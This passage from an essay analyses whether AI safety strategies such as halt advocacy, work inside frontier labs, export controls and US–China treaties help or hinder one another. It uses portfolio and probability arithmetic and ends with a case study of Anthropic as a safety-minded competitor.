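# How AI safety strategies help or hinder one another

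## Four strategies pursued at once, and the dispute over whether they fit together

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four kinds: an AI system that pursues goals its makers never intended and escapes human control; terrorists or reckless people who use AI to do something such as make a biological weapon; a war between great powers over the technology; and a dictatorship, or some other bad arrangement, that AI makes permanent. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at every kind of intellectual work.

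People who take these risks seriously disagree about what to do, and they are pursuing four strategies at once. Some campaign for a halt to developing more powerful AI. Some work inside the companies that build it. Some try to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, and others seek agreements between governments. All four strategies draw on the same small community for money, staff and political capital, so it matters whether they help or hinder one another.

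### What each strategy needs

Halt advocacy means campaigning for a pause or ban on developing more powerful AI. One of its main proponents is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Barnett and Scher work. They want a worldwide halt, lasting decades if necessary, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, so for now they ask for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let governments stop dangerous projects if they chose to. A halt would work only if enough officials saw the danger in time, it covered every country able to build the systems, and inspectors could catch cheats. Inspection is feasible largely because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, though better algorithms could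 reduce the number needed. The halt must also be worth the delay to AI's benefits. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks it easily is, because she considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule beside those of under-regulation and sees little risk that a world that stopped would fail to start again.

The inside-lab strategy is for people who expect somebody to build these systems anyway. They work at, found or advise the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes how this strategy might end well. Companies that take the risk seriously get ahead of those that do not. On the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasts. They use the pause and their very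 advanced AIs to work on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend, and release the result just before the rival catches up. The plan requires the careful companies to have a lead and be willing to give it up. It also requires alignment to be solvable in a few months of hard work, since Alexander's examples of a lead are two and six months. He calls the plan dangerous and would much prefer a global pause, but he wants the plan ready in case no such pause happens.

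The democratic-lead strategy applies similar reasoning to countries. Its supporters want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in AI, mainly through export controls. These are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a licence for it, and here they chiefly cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that many safety advocates, including his company, had pushed for chip controls and transparency laws because little else had seemed possible. For the strategy to work, the lead must be real and measurable, the controls must withstand smuggling, and security must be good enough to keep spies from copying the models. If the aim is safety, the leading country must also use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

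The treaty strategy seeks agreements between states, above all the United States and China, that limit dangerous AI. Its most detailed recent statement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier development, so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. Such a deal need not stop progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy could double every year even under the slowdown. The treaty strategy overlaps with the halt strategy because a lasting halt needs an agreement between states, but such an agreement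 can also stop short of a halt.

Both governments would have to want the deal, and each would have to be able to check on the other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Such checks require public servants who understand the models. Some countries now employ them in government institutes that test advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

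### Where the demands conflict on paper

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. They present these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be a mixture, but the pure versions are useful because each rules out something that one of the four strategies needs.

In a global halt, governments shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere and keep them shut for years. Even the most careful company and the friendliest government could not race. No lab could take its research to the edge of superintelligence to study alignment there, which is central to the plan Alexander describes. Developers probably could not keep publishing powerful models for anyone to download either, because once the models had spread far enough, no authority could find and stop every copy.

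A US national project is the most extreme form of the democratic-lead strategy. The US government takes increasing control of American AI development, denies the technology to rivals and races to superintelligence, hoping for an advantage so large that it can shut down competing projects and make other countries accept its rules. China seems unlikely to sign an equal treaty with a government attempting this. Barnett and Scher expect the attempt to alarm China, which might respond by racing too or by sabotage. In a race, the leading country also cannot pause long enough to solve the safety problems if they need years or decades of work.

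Light-touch regulation is roughly the present arrangement. Company heads and boards decide what to build, and the government intervenes little, though it may help with security. This suits the inside-lab strategy and provokes China less than a military project would. However, no public authority can set the pace of development. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how such a world stays stable, but they can imagine three tolerable endings: an American advantage that forces others into an agreement, defensive technology strong enough to counter hostile AI, or a verified international deal. They note that people could work towards all three at once, but they consider that portfolio fragile because all three require alignment to be fairly easy.

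In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put forward the idea of mutual threats of sabotage, under which the United States and China each hold back because the other could wreck its most advanced AI projects, by cyberattack or in the extreme by destroying data centres. This requires projects that are secure enough to keep terrorists out but exposed enough for a rival state to watch and damage. A country trying to protect a lead wants its projects secure against rival states too. Barnett and Scher's research questions reflect this conflict, asking how a national project could be secured against open attack, for instance with a data centre in a bunker, and, for the sabotage scenario, whether countries could agree to prohibit data centres in bunkers.

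They also rate how much of each danger remains in each scenario:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the judgements of two researchers who both regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Someone who thought alignment easy would fill in the first column differently and might well rank the scenarios differently. The table also omits how likely each scenario is, and Barnett and Scher themselves list difficulty of implementation as the first drawback of a halt.

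The end states exclude one another on paper, but the preparations for them are often compatible. Barnett and Scher point out that export controls, better security for models and good intelligence about other countries' progress would help both a national project and a halt. If the American lead over China were large, the United States could stop first and use the time to negotiate; if it were small, the two countries would have to stop together. A national project that merged the American labs would also leave fewer developers to halt. But the same tools can work against a halt. Export controls might push China to build its own chip industry, and a government that hoped to enforce a halt through mechanisms built into chips would then lose control over China's supply. Listing scenarios cannot settle which effect is larger, because that depends on facts about Chinese industry and diplomacy.

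### Two camps, two plans or one portfolio

Some people suspected that some of these efforts undo others before the current dispute began. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR AI published in 2024, reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Interviewers asked what big mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Worries about AI safety had contributed to the creation of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five of the 17 thought the companies' existence was probably bad because they may have brought powerful AI closer and fuelled a race. Daniel Filan said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Three of the 17 thought that calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one favoured a pause. Nora Belrose objected that a pause would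 confine alignment researchers to weak models, make a sudden jump in abilities more likely once it ended, and drive development to places with looser rules.

Jamie Bernardi, however, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, since the release of ChatGPT drew policymakers' attention to AI. Filan thought the movement had to balance an "inside game" of influencing the companies with an "outside game" of pressuring them, and found it hard to tell which works. Five interviewees criticised the labs, but the other twelve did not necessarily support them, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Nobody from MIRI took part, which probably reduced the number who favoured a halt. Still, some of the 17 interviewees considered the strategy of working inside the labs one of the movement's errors, while others said the same of advocating a halt.

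In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, divided the AI safety community into two camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* quotes him as saying that one camp would "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically hold that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country should therefore build it first. The other camp would not race at all, because it expects the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or lethal. The inside-lab and democratic-lead strategies fall mostly in the first camp and halt advocacy falls in the second, with treaties closer to the second.

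*Plan 1 and Plan 2* rejects the division and offers another. Some people try to get international coordination to stop the race, and others try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Their choice depends on how hard they think alignment is and how likely they think governments are to cooperate, and the two plans "are not opposed to each other". The post also argues that far more funding seems to go to surviving the race than to stopping it, so an extra dollar may do more good on stopping it, even in the view of a donor who puts more hope in the other plan. It gives no figures for this, and it was written by a self-described pessimist about alignment who was then moving into work on stopping the race.

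*Plan 1 and Plan 2* also objects that naming sides helps to create them. It describes some people who sincerely think the race can't be stopped, and others who want the status of getting there first and have talked themselves into a safety reason for it. The two groups often share workplaces and friends. If everyone is asked which side they are on, it argues, the sincere people will move closer to the status-seekers, and support for an international stop will become a sign of which group someone belongs to when it could have been common ground. One commenter was not persuaded that the plans are compatible, and saw a direct trade-off between them because people who aren't trying to stop the race, and who think their own side is more careful, have a reason to race faster.

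The two-camp picture has also become harder to apply. Katie McQue's NPR guide *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, wrote in June 2026 that it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

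Many people on both sides of Tegmark's line believe the portfolio claim, which holds that the AI safety community should support a portfolio of strategies, backed at the same time and judged as a whole. They reason that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, how soon superintelligence will come, or whether the United States and China can cooperate. No single strategy works in all of those futures, so the community needs something ready for each. This is a prudent response to uncertainty, but it leaves open what to do when backing one strategy makes another less likely to succeed.

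People have been arguing since the autumn of 2026 about whether these strategies fit together. Alexander accepts the portfolio approach, which means working as hard as possible for a global pause while keeping the inside-lab plan in good order as a backup. He complains that some campaigners now sacrifice the backup for a tiny gain in the odds of a pause, or for none. He calls their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". It holds that companies, employees and countries that take the risk seriously should stop whatever everyone else does. If they did, and the race went on, the careful labs would have neither the lead nor the staff that the backup requires.

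Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the backup amounts in practice to open American chauvinism about AI, the view that we are the good ones and so should accelerate before the bad ones catch up. Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer that his first choice is still a mutual pause among governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander has picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A single lab could halt its work on new capabilities, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. That would risk less of its lead, but the lab would have to judge whether a rival's slowdown was a response to its own, and Irving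 admits that companies are not used to acting on such ambiguous evidence.

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that helping one plan can hurt the other, but thinks this is often false of the particular actions in question. He argues that public awareness, informed politicians, verification technology and companies that take alignment seriously all help both plans, though not equally. He expects even reasonable forms of the call to stop to do the backup plan more good than harm, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether the net effect is positive or negative. He also agrees with Alexander that the world as a whole should work for a pause and prepare for a race, but finds it much less obvious whether any one person or organisation should do both.

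## When hedging works and when one bet spoils another

Alexander and Mowshowitz agree that helping one plan can hurt another, but disagree about how often this happens. Arithmetic can show how much harm a second strategy can do to the first before a community would be better off without the second, though it cannot settle how often such harm occurs. The idea of a portfolio comes from investing, where the case for spreading one's money is very strong, but that case depends on a condition that rival AI safety strategies may not meet.

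### Why spreading money works for an investor

The economist Harry Markowitz gave the case its mathematical form. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, assumed that investors like a high expected return and dislike variance, which is the average squared distance between a return and its expected value. Suppose an investor puts a fraction w₁ of the money in one asset and w₂ in another, and the standard deviations of their returns (the square roots of their variances) are σ₁ and σ₂. The expected return of the mix is the weighted average of the two expected returns. The variance of the mix is

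w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here ρ is the correlation between the two returns. It is 1 when they move in lockstep, 0 when neither helps to predict the other, and −1 when they move in exactly opposite ways. If the assets are equally risky and each gets half the money, the variance of the mix is (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance of either asset alone. A correlation of 0 halves the variance, 0.5 removes a quarter of it, and 1 removes none. If the two assets also have the same expected return, splitting the money does not lower the expected return.

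The number of holdings matters less than how closely their returns move together. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that mixes railways with utilities, mines and factories, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls the resulting limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance". If every pair of equally risky assets has a correlation of 0.5, an investor who buys thousands of them still cannot get the variance below half that of a single asset.

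Markowitz states the condition in a footnote to the 1952 paper, noting that his results about expected returns depend on those returns being independent of the particular investor's portfolio. They usually are, since buying a hundred railway shares doesn't change how the railway runs, and buying a mining share as well doesn't harm it. The formula accounts for assets that move together, but not for an investor who changes how they perform.

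### When one success may be enough

If either a treaty or a careful lab would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, the goal is to maximize the chance that at least one of them works, rather than to get a steady return. Venture capitalists are in a similar position, since one enormous success can pay for all their failures. *Picking Winners* (2017) treats choosing start-ups as the problem of finding the portfolio with the highest probability of containing at least one winner.

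Suppose two strategies each have a 0.3 chance of success on their own. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.51. In general, the chance that at least one succeeds is the sum of their individual chances minus the chance that both succeed. If both strategies have the same chance p and their outcomes have correlation ρ, both succeed with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, so the chance of at least one success falls to 0.6 − 0.195 = 0.405. With perfect correlation it falls to 0.3, the same as for one strategy alone.

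In all of these cases, each strategy keeps its 0.3 chance of success. Now suppose that pursuing both lowers each one's chance to q. If they are otherwise independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)². This is 0.36 when q is 0.2, which is still better than one strategy alone, but 0.2775 when q is 0.15, which is worse. The two options are equal when 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.3, so q = 1 − √0.7, or about 0.163. A community that cares only whether at least one strategy succeeds should therefore pursue both unless doing so lowers each one's chance by more than about 45%.

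Correlation between the strategies shrinks that margin. At a correlation of 0.5, the break-even value rises to about 0.215. A fall to 0.2 would therefore leave the correlated pair below 0.3, although an independent pair would stay above it.

| Case | Chance of each strategy | Correlation | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy alone | 0.3 | n/a | 0.3 |
| Two, independent | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 |
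| Two, correlated | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Two, perfectly correlated | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Each lowers the other | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Each lowers the other further | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2775 |
| Each lowers the other, correlated | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Each raises the other | 0.4 | 0 | 0.64 |

The margin is much smaller when the added strategy is unlikely to work. Suppose A has a 0.3 chance of success and B only 0.05. Adding B is worthwhile only if it lowers A's chance by less than about 0.037. Alexander's complaint about campaigners who sacrifice the backup for a tiny gain in the odds of a pause follows this reasoning. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how likely a pause is and how much the campaigning reduces the backup's chance, and nobody has measured either.

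### Telling interference from overlap and correlation

If strategies A and B each have a 0.3 chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51. This is 0.09 less than the sum of their chances because the sum counts twice the cases where both succeed. The gap is therefore not evidence that the strategies interfere with each other.

Correlation means that two strategies, A and B, tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same facts. Learning that B had failed would be a reason to be more pessimistic about A, but cancelling B beforehand would not have helped A. Interference means that A is less likely to succeed if people pursue B than if they don't. Complementarity means that pursuing B makes A more likely to succeed.

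We can seldom tell from the combined figure alone which of these is happening. If both strategies keep their 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how they are correlated. Only a figure outside that range proves that one strategy changed the other's odds. Within the range, we need separate evidence about A. Since nobody can observe the same situation both with and without B, that evidence is usually indirect: what officials or rivals did after B began, what reasons they gave, and how A fared where B was absent.

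The same distinction arises in technical safety research. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine "defence in depth", which means stacking several protections so that one can fail without disaster. If ten techniques each fail a tenth of the time, all ten would fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different conditions from the rest to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. They treat compatibility between techniques as a separate question, since some methods fit easily into today's way of training models and others would need a different one.

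Improving each bet separately is a poor substitute for making the bets less alike. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) models the risk that a fund with 40 identical investments ends up with no "unicorn", a start-up worth over a billion dollars. If the companies are independent, doubling each one's chance of becoming a unicorn from 2% to 4% cuts that risk from 44.5% to 19.6%. In the correlated model, the same improvement cuts it only from 54.6% to 33.4%.

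The search for a COVID-19 vaccine comes close to pure hedging, and its numbers resemble those in the example. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) models a vaccine candidate as succeeding only if four conditions hold. A vaccine must be possible (0.9), the general technology, or "platform", must work (0.8 for established ones), the particular variety of that platform must work (0.8), and the candidate itself must work (0.5 by the last stage of trials). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.288 chance of success. Two such candidates on different established platforms share only the first condition, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.48. If they are the same variety on the same platform, they share the first three conditions, and the probability drops to 0.43.

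The US government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, acted on this logic. Its chief operating officer told the Senate that the team aimed for two vaccine candidates on each of four platforms (Perna 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). Paying for a protein vaccine did not make an mRNA vaccine less likely to work in the body. But the manufacturers needed many of the same supplies, including raw materials, vials and syringes, so one programme could have left another short. Perna describes how the government looked for bottlenecks in the supply chain and paid to relieve them. A shortage of experienced AI researchers or of senators' attention is harder to fix with money.

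### How one strategy changes another's chances

AI safety strategies interfere with one another most simply by competing for money and people. A researcher who joins a frontier lab cannot spend the same years testing models for a government, and a donor can spend each dollar only once. But the supply of money and people is not fixed. A campaign may bring in donors who would never have funded technical research, and a lab may train people who later leave for a government institute. In the replies to *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post about diversification in philanthropy, one commenter argues that people and reputation compound, because good people attract more good people, and money and influence follow. A strategy that draws on the shared supply this year may therefore add to it over ten years, but much of that gain would come too late if superintelligence arrives in three.

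Strategies can also change what third parties do, especially governments and rival companies. A lab founded to promote safety may spur its competitors to move faster. If a government's own experts promise it a decisive lead, it may lose interest in a treaty, and the other government may conclude that the treaty offer was never serious. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that newly rich lab employees may give the few existing advocacy groups more money than they can use well and provoke a forceful backlash. These effects can be helpful too. Officials may be more willing to negotiate with other countries after a campaign persuades them of the danger, and a company that shows a safety measure is affordable makes it easier for legislators to require it of everyone.

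A shared reputation is slow to build and easy to spoil. If a group that wants to ban superintelligence, a lab that is building it carefully and a think tank that wants tighter chip controls all say they worry about AI safety, outsiders may not distinguish between them. One group's exaggeration or scandal then damages the others' credibility. Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* named putting people off with weird or extreme views as one mistake. A forecast that comes true or a solid piece of research also makes audiences more willing to listen to people who had no part in it. The strength of both effects depends on whether the audience lumps the groups together, and a senator's staff may be better at telling them apart than the general public.

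These routes often operate at once and in opposite directions, so a plausible story about one of them is weak evidence about the overall effect. A new campaign might take staff from a research group while making politicians more willing to read the group's work. The campaign helps the group only if it raises the group's chance of success on net.

### Backfires, thresholds and different possible worlds

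The example so far assumes that failure leaves the world as it was. An investor's loss is similarly limited, since a share can't fall below zero. But a failed AI safety strategy can leave things worse than if nobody had tried it. Suppose a success is worth 100 points. Adding an independent strategy B to A raises the chance of at least one success by 0.21, an expected gain of 21 points. If B's attempt leaves the world 50 points worse off whenever both strategies fail, the expected loss is 0.49 × 50 = 24.5 points. Adding B then does more harm than good even though it never lowers A's chance of success, so a test for interference would miss the harm.

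Critics say that several strategies, including founding safety-minded labs, undermine others. In the comments on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one person who was then working mostly towards international coordination said that others were wary of a pause because it might become less stable the longer it lasted, and because the institutions enforcing it might turn into a stifling bureaucracy that made sensible work on AI harder.

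Whether to hedge also depends on how much each strategy can achieve with less money. Suppose a donor has just enough to give one strategy its full 0.3 chance of success. If half the money buys half the chance, splitting the budget gives two strategies 0.15 each, for a combined chance of only 0.2775. Splitting is better only if returns diminish enough that half the money buys more than about 54% of the chance. There is some evidence of diminishing returns in vaccine research. Gouglas and Marsh (2021), in *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, surveyed the stakeholders of a non-profit funder and found that they valued each further investment in the same type of platform less. The opposite happens when a project needs a minimum sum. *On not diversifying charity* mentions donations that achieve nothing until the charity can afford one more project.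 If neither strategy can succeed on half the budget, splitting it reduces the chance of success from 0.3 to zero.

This is why the usual advice depends on how much a donor gives. A small gift hardly changes how much good the next dollar does, so the donor may as well give it all to the best option. *Philanthropic diversification* adds that very large gifts, and gifts to very small charities, run into diminishing returns. Many small donors who pick the same option at once also run into them, unless they coordinate.

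The complication that most favours a portfolio is that its strategies may suit different worlds. Suppose governments are equally likely to be willing or unwilling to cooperate. Strategy A succeeds with probability 0.6 if they are willing and never if they aren't, while strategy B succeeds with probability 0.6 if they are unwilling and never otherwise. Each has an overall chance of 0.3, as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6. The correlation between their successes is about −0.43. The pair would still do better than one strategy alone unless mutual interference at least halved each strategy's chance in the world it suits.

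Some funders look for such pairs. In another reply to *Uncorrelated Bets*, someone who works on climate grants at Founders Pledge describes seeking approaches that matter more when others fail, such as removing carbon from the air in case emissions fall too slowly. Large philanthropic funders apply a similar idea to whole sets of beliefs and call it worldview diversification.

However, strategies with different labels can depend on the same conditions, which is easy to miss. If both strategies have a 0.6 chance of success where alignment is fairly easy and none elsewhere, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.42. The three tolerable endings that Barnett and Scher imagined under light-touch regulation shared a dependence of this kind. Strategies that rely on the same few donors also share a weakness, whatever they assume about the technology.

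### When nobody chooses the whole portfolio

An investor or a government can decide what goes into its portfolio, but no one makes that decision for the AI safety community. Dozens of groups decide independently whether to found a company, start a campaign or draft a bill, and everyone else has to deal with the consequences.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why such a group may do too much even if all its members want only the common good. Suppose each of N people could alone take a step that would do harm. Each estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each person has a chance p of misjudging the step, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

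The formula for the chance of at least one success also gives the chance that somebody makes a particular mistake, and both chances rise with the number of independent attempts. If the true value of the step is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single person takes it about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people takes it about 50% of the time. So if a new strategy would damage the others, the group most likely to launch it is the one that most underestimates the damage.

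The curse also works in reverse when any member can block something good, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it. A joint pause by careful labs would be vulnerable in this way. If five labs each had a 16% chance of mistaking a good pause for a bad one, at least one would refuse 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool their information before acting. They can consider that their view would be the deciding one only if everyone else had looked at the same question and held back. Or they can defer to a group decision while still disagreeing with it.

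*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through the second idea using 15 people who must decide whether to publish a paper that is as likely to be harmful as good. Each has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If everyone acts on a favourable impression, a harmful paper gets published about 99% of the time. If they all reason strategically, each person with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of only about 15%, and the post's formulas then give a 43% chance that a harmful paper comes out. If they talk to one another and take a majority vote, the chance falls below 2%.

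The strongest objection is historical, and the proposers raised it themselves. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, admit that under their principle Galileo should apparently have stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The principle would also have meant that Daniel Ellsberg should not leak the Pentagon Papers, if the only people with a say were the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession about history. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective, and that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones.

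How far the curse applies therefore depends on what else restrains people. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often contain the damage. A chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug molecule because later trials exist to catch the bad ones. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he counts future AI as all three. Others can usually contain the damage from a failed advocacy group by ignoring it, but a new frontier lab that speeds up the race is harder to undo.

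The model probably overstates the number of independent judgements in a community this small. People who read the same essays and work in the same few offices make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, four people would go wrong no more often than one, and a vote among them would correct nothing. Shared errors therefore reduce both the added risk from having more people and the benefit of a vote.

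### The case for diversifying even so

Wanting to be sure of having made some difference is a bad reason for a donor to diversify. *Against Diversification* shows that this wish can lead a donor to reject an option that is better for the world, however cautious one is about the world's fate, because the donor's own gift is less certain to matter. A community that wants to avoid catastrophe should care much more about whether it happens than about who can take credit for preventing it.

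Two independent strategies with similar prospects can greatly reduce each other's chances and still be worth pursuing together. They can withstand even more interference if they would succeed in different circumstances. Evidence that one strategy interferes with another is therefore not enough reason to abandon either. The harm must also be large compared with what the second strategy contributes, which is hard to show when both are serious contenders and easy to show when the second is unlikely to succeed.

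Uncertainty about which strategy is better strengthens the case for hedging when there is time to learn. Suppose each strategy's true chance of success is independently either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability, and only one can receive full support in the end. Someone who commits now has an average chance of 0.3. Someone who can try both on a small scale, find out which is better and then commit has an average chance of 0.4. This works only if both strategies are still available when that person is ready to choose. One reply to *Uncorrelated Bets* makes this point about charities, noting that a group that gets no money may close, which discourages other founders from starting something similar. Similarly, it would be hard to assemble expertise in verifying a treaty in the month that two governments decided they wanted one.

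Not every organisation needs to pursue every strategy. A group can specialise in campaigning for a halt if others cover the remaining possibilities, and it may campaign better because it has no lab to defend. Neglect is then a sensible guide to where the next dollar or researcher should go, as *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued about funding, unless others have avoided a strategy because they think it would wreck their own.

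## Anthropic as a safety-minded competitor at the frontier

Many campaigners for a halt to AI development think that working on safety inside AI labs undermines their strategy, and Anthropic is their main example. People worried about AI founded and funded the company, which now builds some of the most capable models in the world. If careful labs make a halt less likely, there should be evidence of it in Anthropic's case.

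### What the founders wanted

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its handling of the risks of ever larger models, and started their own company in 2021. Alexander recalled in a 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that they billed the company as an even more safety-conscious alternative to OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's $580 million funding round came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements that had worried about AI for years.

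*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding idea as a middle way between refusing to build AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. Anthropic would show that a company could be careful and still make money, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

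The plan needs a company near the front, because rivals have little reason to copy a laggard and researchers can't study the most capable models without access to them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply to a critic, in which he says he has learned repeatedly that the strategy works far better from the frontier. Anthropic has reached the frontier. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts the company's valuation in February 2026 at $380 billion. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports that by early November it was preparing what could be the biggest stock market flotation ever.

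### Another competitor in the race

An extra frontier lab can make it harder to halt AI development. Its rivals have to release models sooner and raise more money to keep up, so dangerous systems arrive earlier and officials have less time to act. Governments also have one more large company to restrain, with its own lobbyists and shareholders.

Alexander's 2022 essay made the close ties between AI safety advocates and AI companies look absurd by imagining similar ties in the energy industry. Exxon and Greenpeace would belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, and that people concerned about safety kept founding the kind of companies they worried about.

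Yet he favored keeping the alliance. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt the companies that could be shamed, and that companies that cared less would take the lead. He asked readers to choose between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048, and admitted that he had made up the dates. He added that if the gap were thirty years instead of four, the delay might matter more than the character of the winner.

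Later critics accused Anthropic's leading researchers, in earnest, of having acted as moderate accelerationists. They said the researchers had helped OpenAI scale up its language models, then left and did the same at a competitor, with the safety community's funding and approval. In the critics' view, the researchers' caution affected how they built the models but did not stop the race from speeding up.

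The company's early conduct only partly supports the charge. *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic's RSP* (2025) records that Anthropic finished its first model, Claude 1, in 2022 and released it in 2023. By then OpenAI's ChatGPT had already set off the commercial rush. Around that time Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic never made this a firm public promise, and in 2024 it advertised Claude 3 as better than its rivals' models. People who supported the company because they expected it to stay behind its rivals were mistaken.

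The reasoning behind the strategy also has no obvious stopping point. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were true, every careful company would have to get ahead of every other careful company. Amodei concedes that Anthropic could have handled this and two other items on the list better. He describes Anthropic's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy use of AI in its own research, which Calvin also complains about, as ordinary business that predates his call for a slowdown.

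In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Headlines set this beside Amodei's call to slow down, which is slightly unfair because his essay appeared on 12 September, partway through the assessment, and the year-on-year estimate does not show whether the company changed its pace afterwards. It also does not show whether OpenAI or Google moved faster because of Anthropic's pace.

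METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that some of what it knows would advance the whole frontier if it got out. Its secrecy limits that harm, but trade secrets leak when staff change jobs and when rivals study finished products.

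### Lending respectability, and keeping quiet

A careful lab might also hurt the case for a halt by making continued development look responsible. Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a stop, made this complaint in 2023 about Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs). In an RSP, a company sets out the safeguards it will need before it builds or releases more dangerous models. They wrote that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. People they lobbied then told them that most of the safety community disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling.

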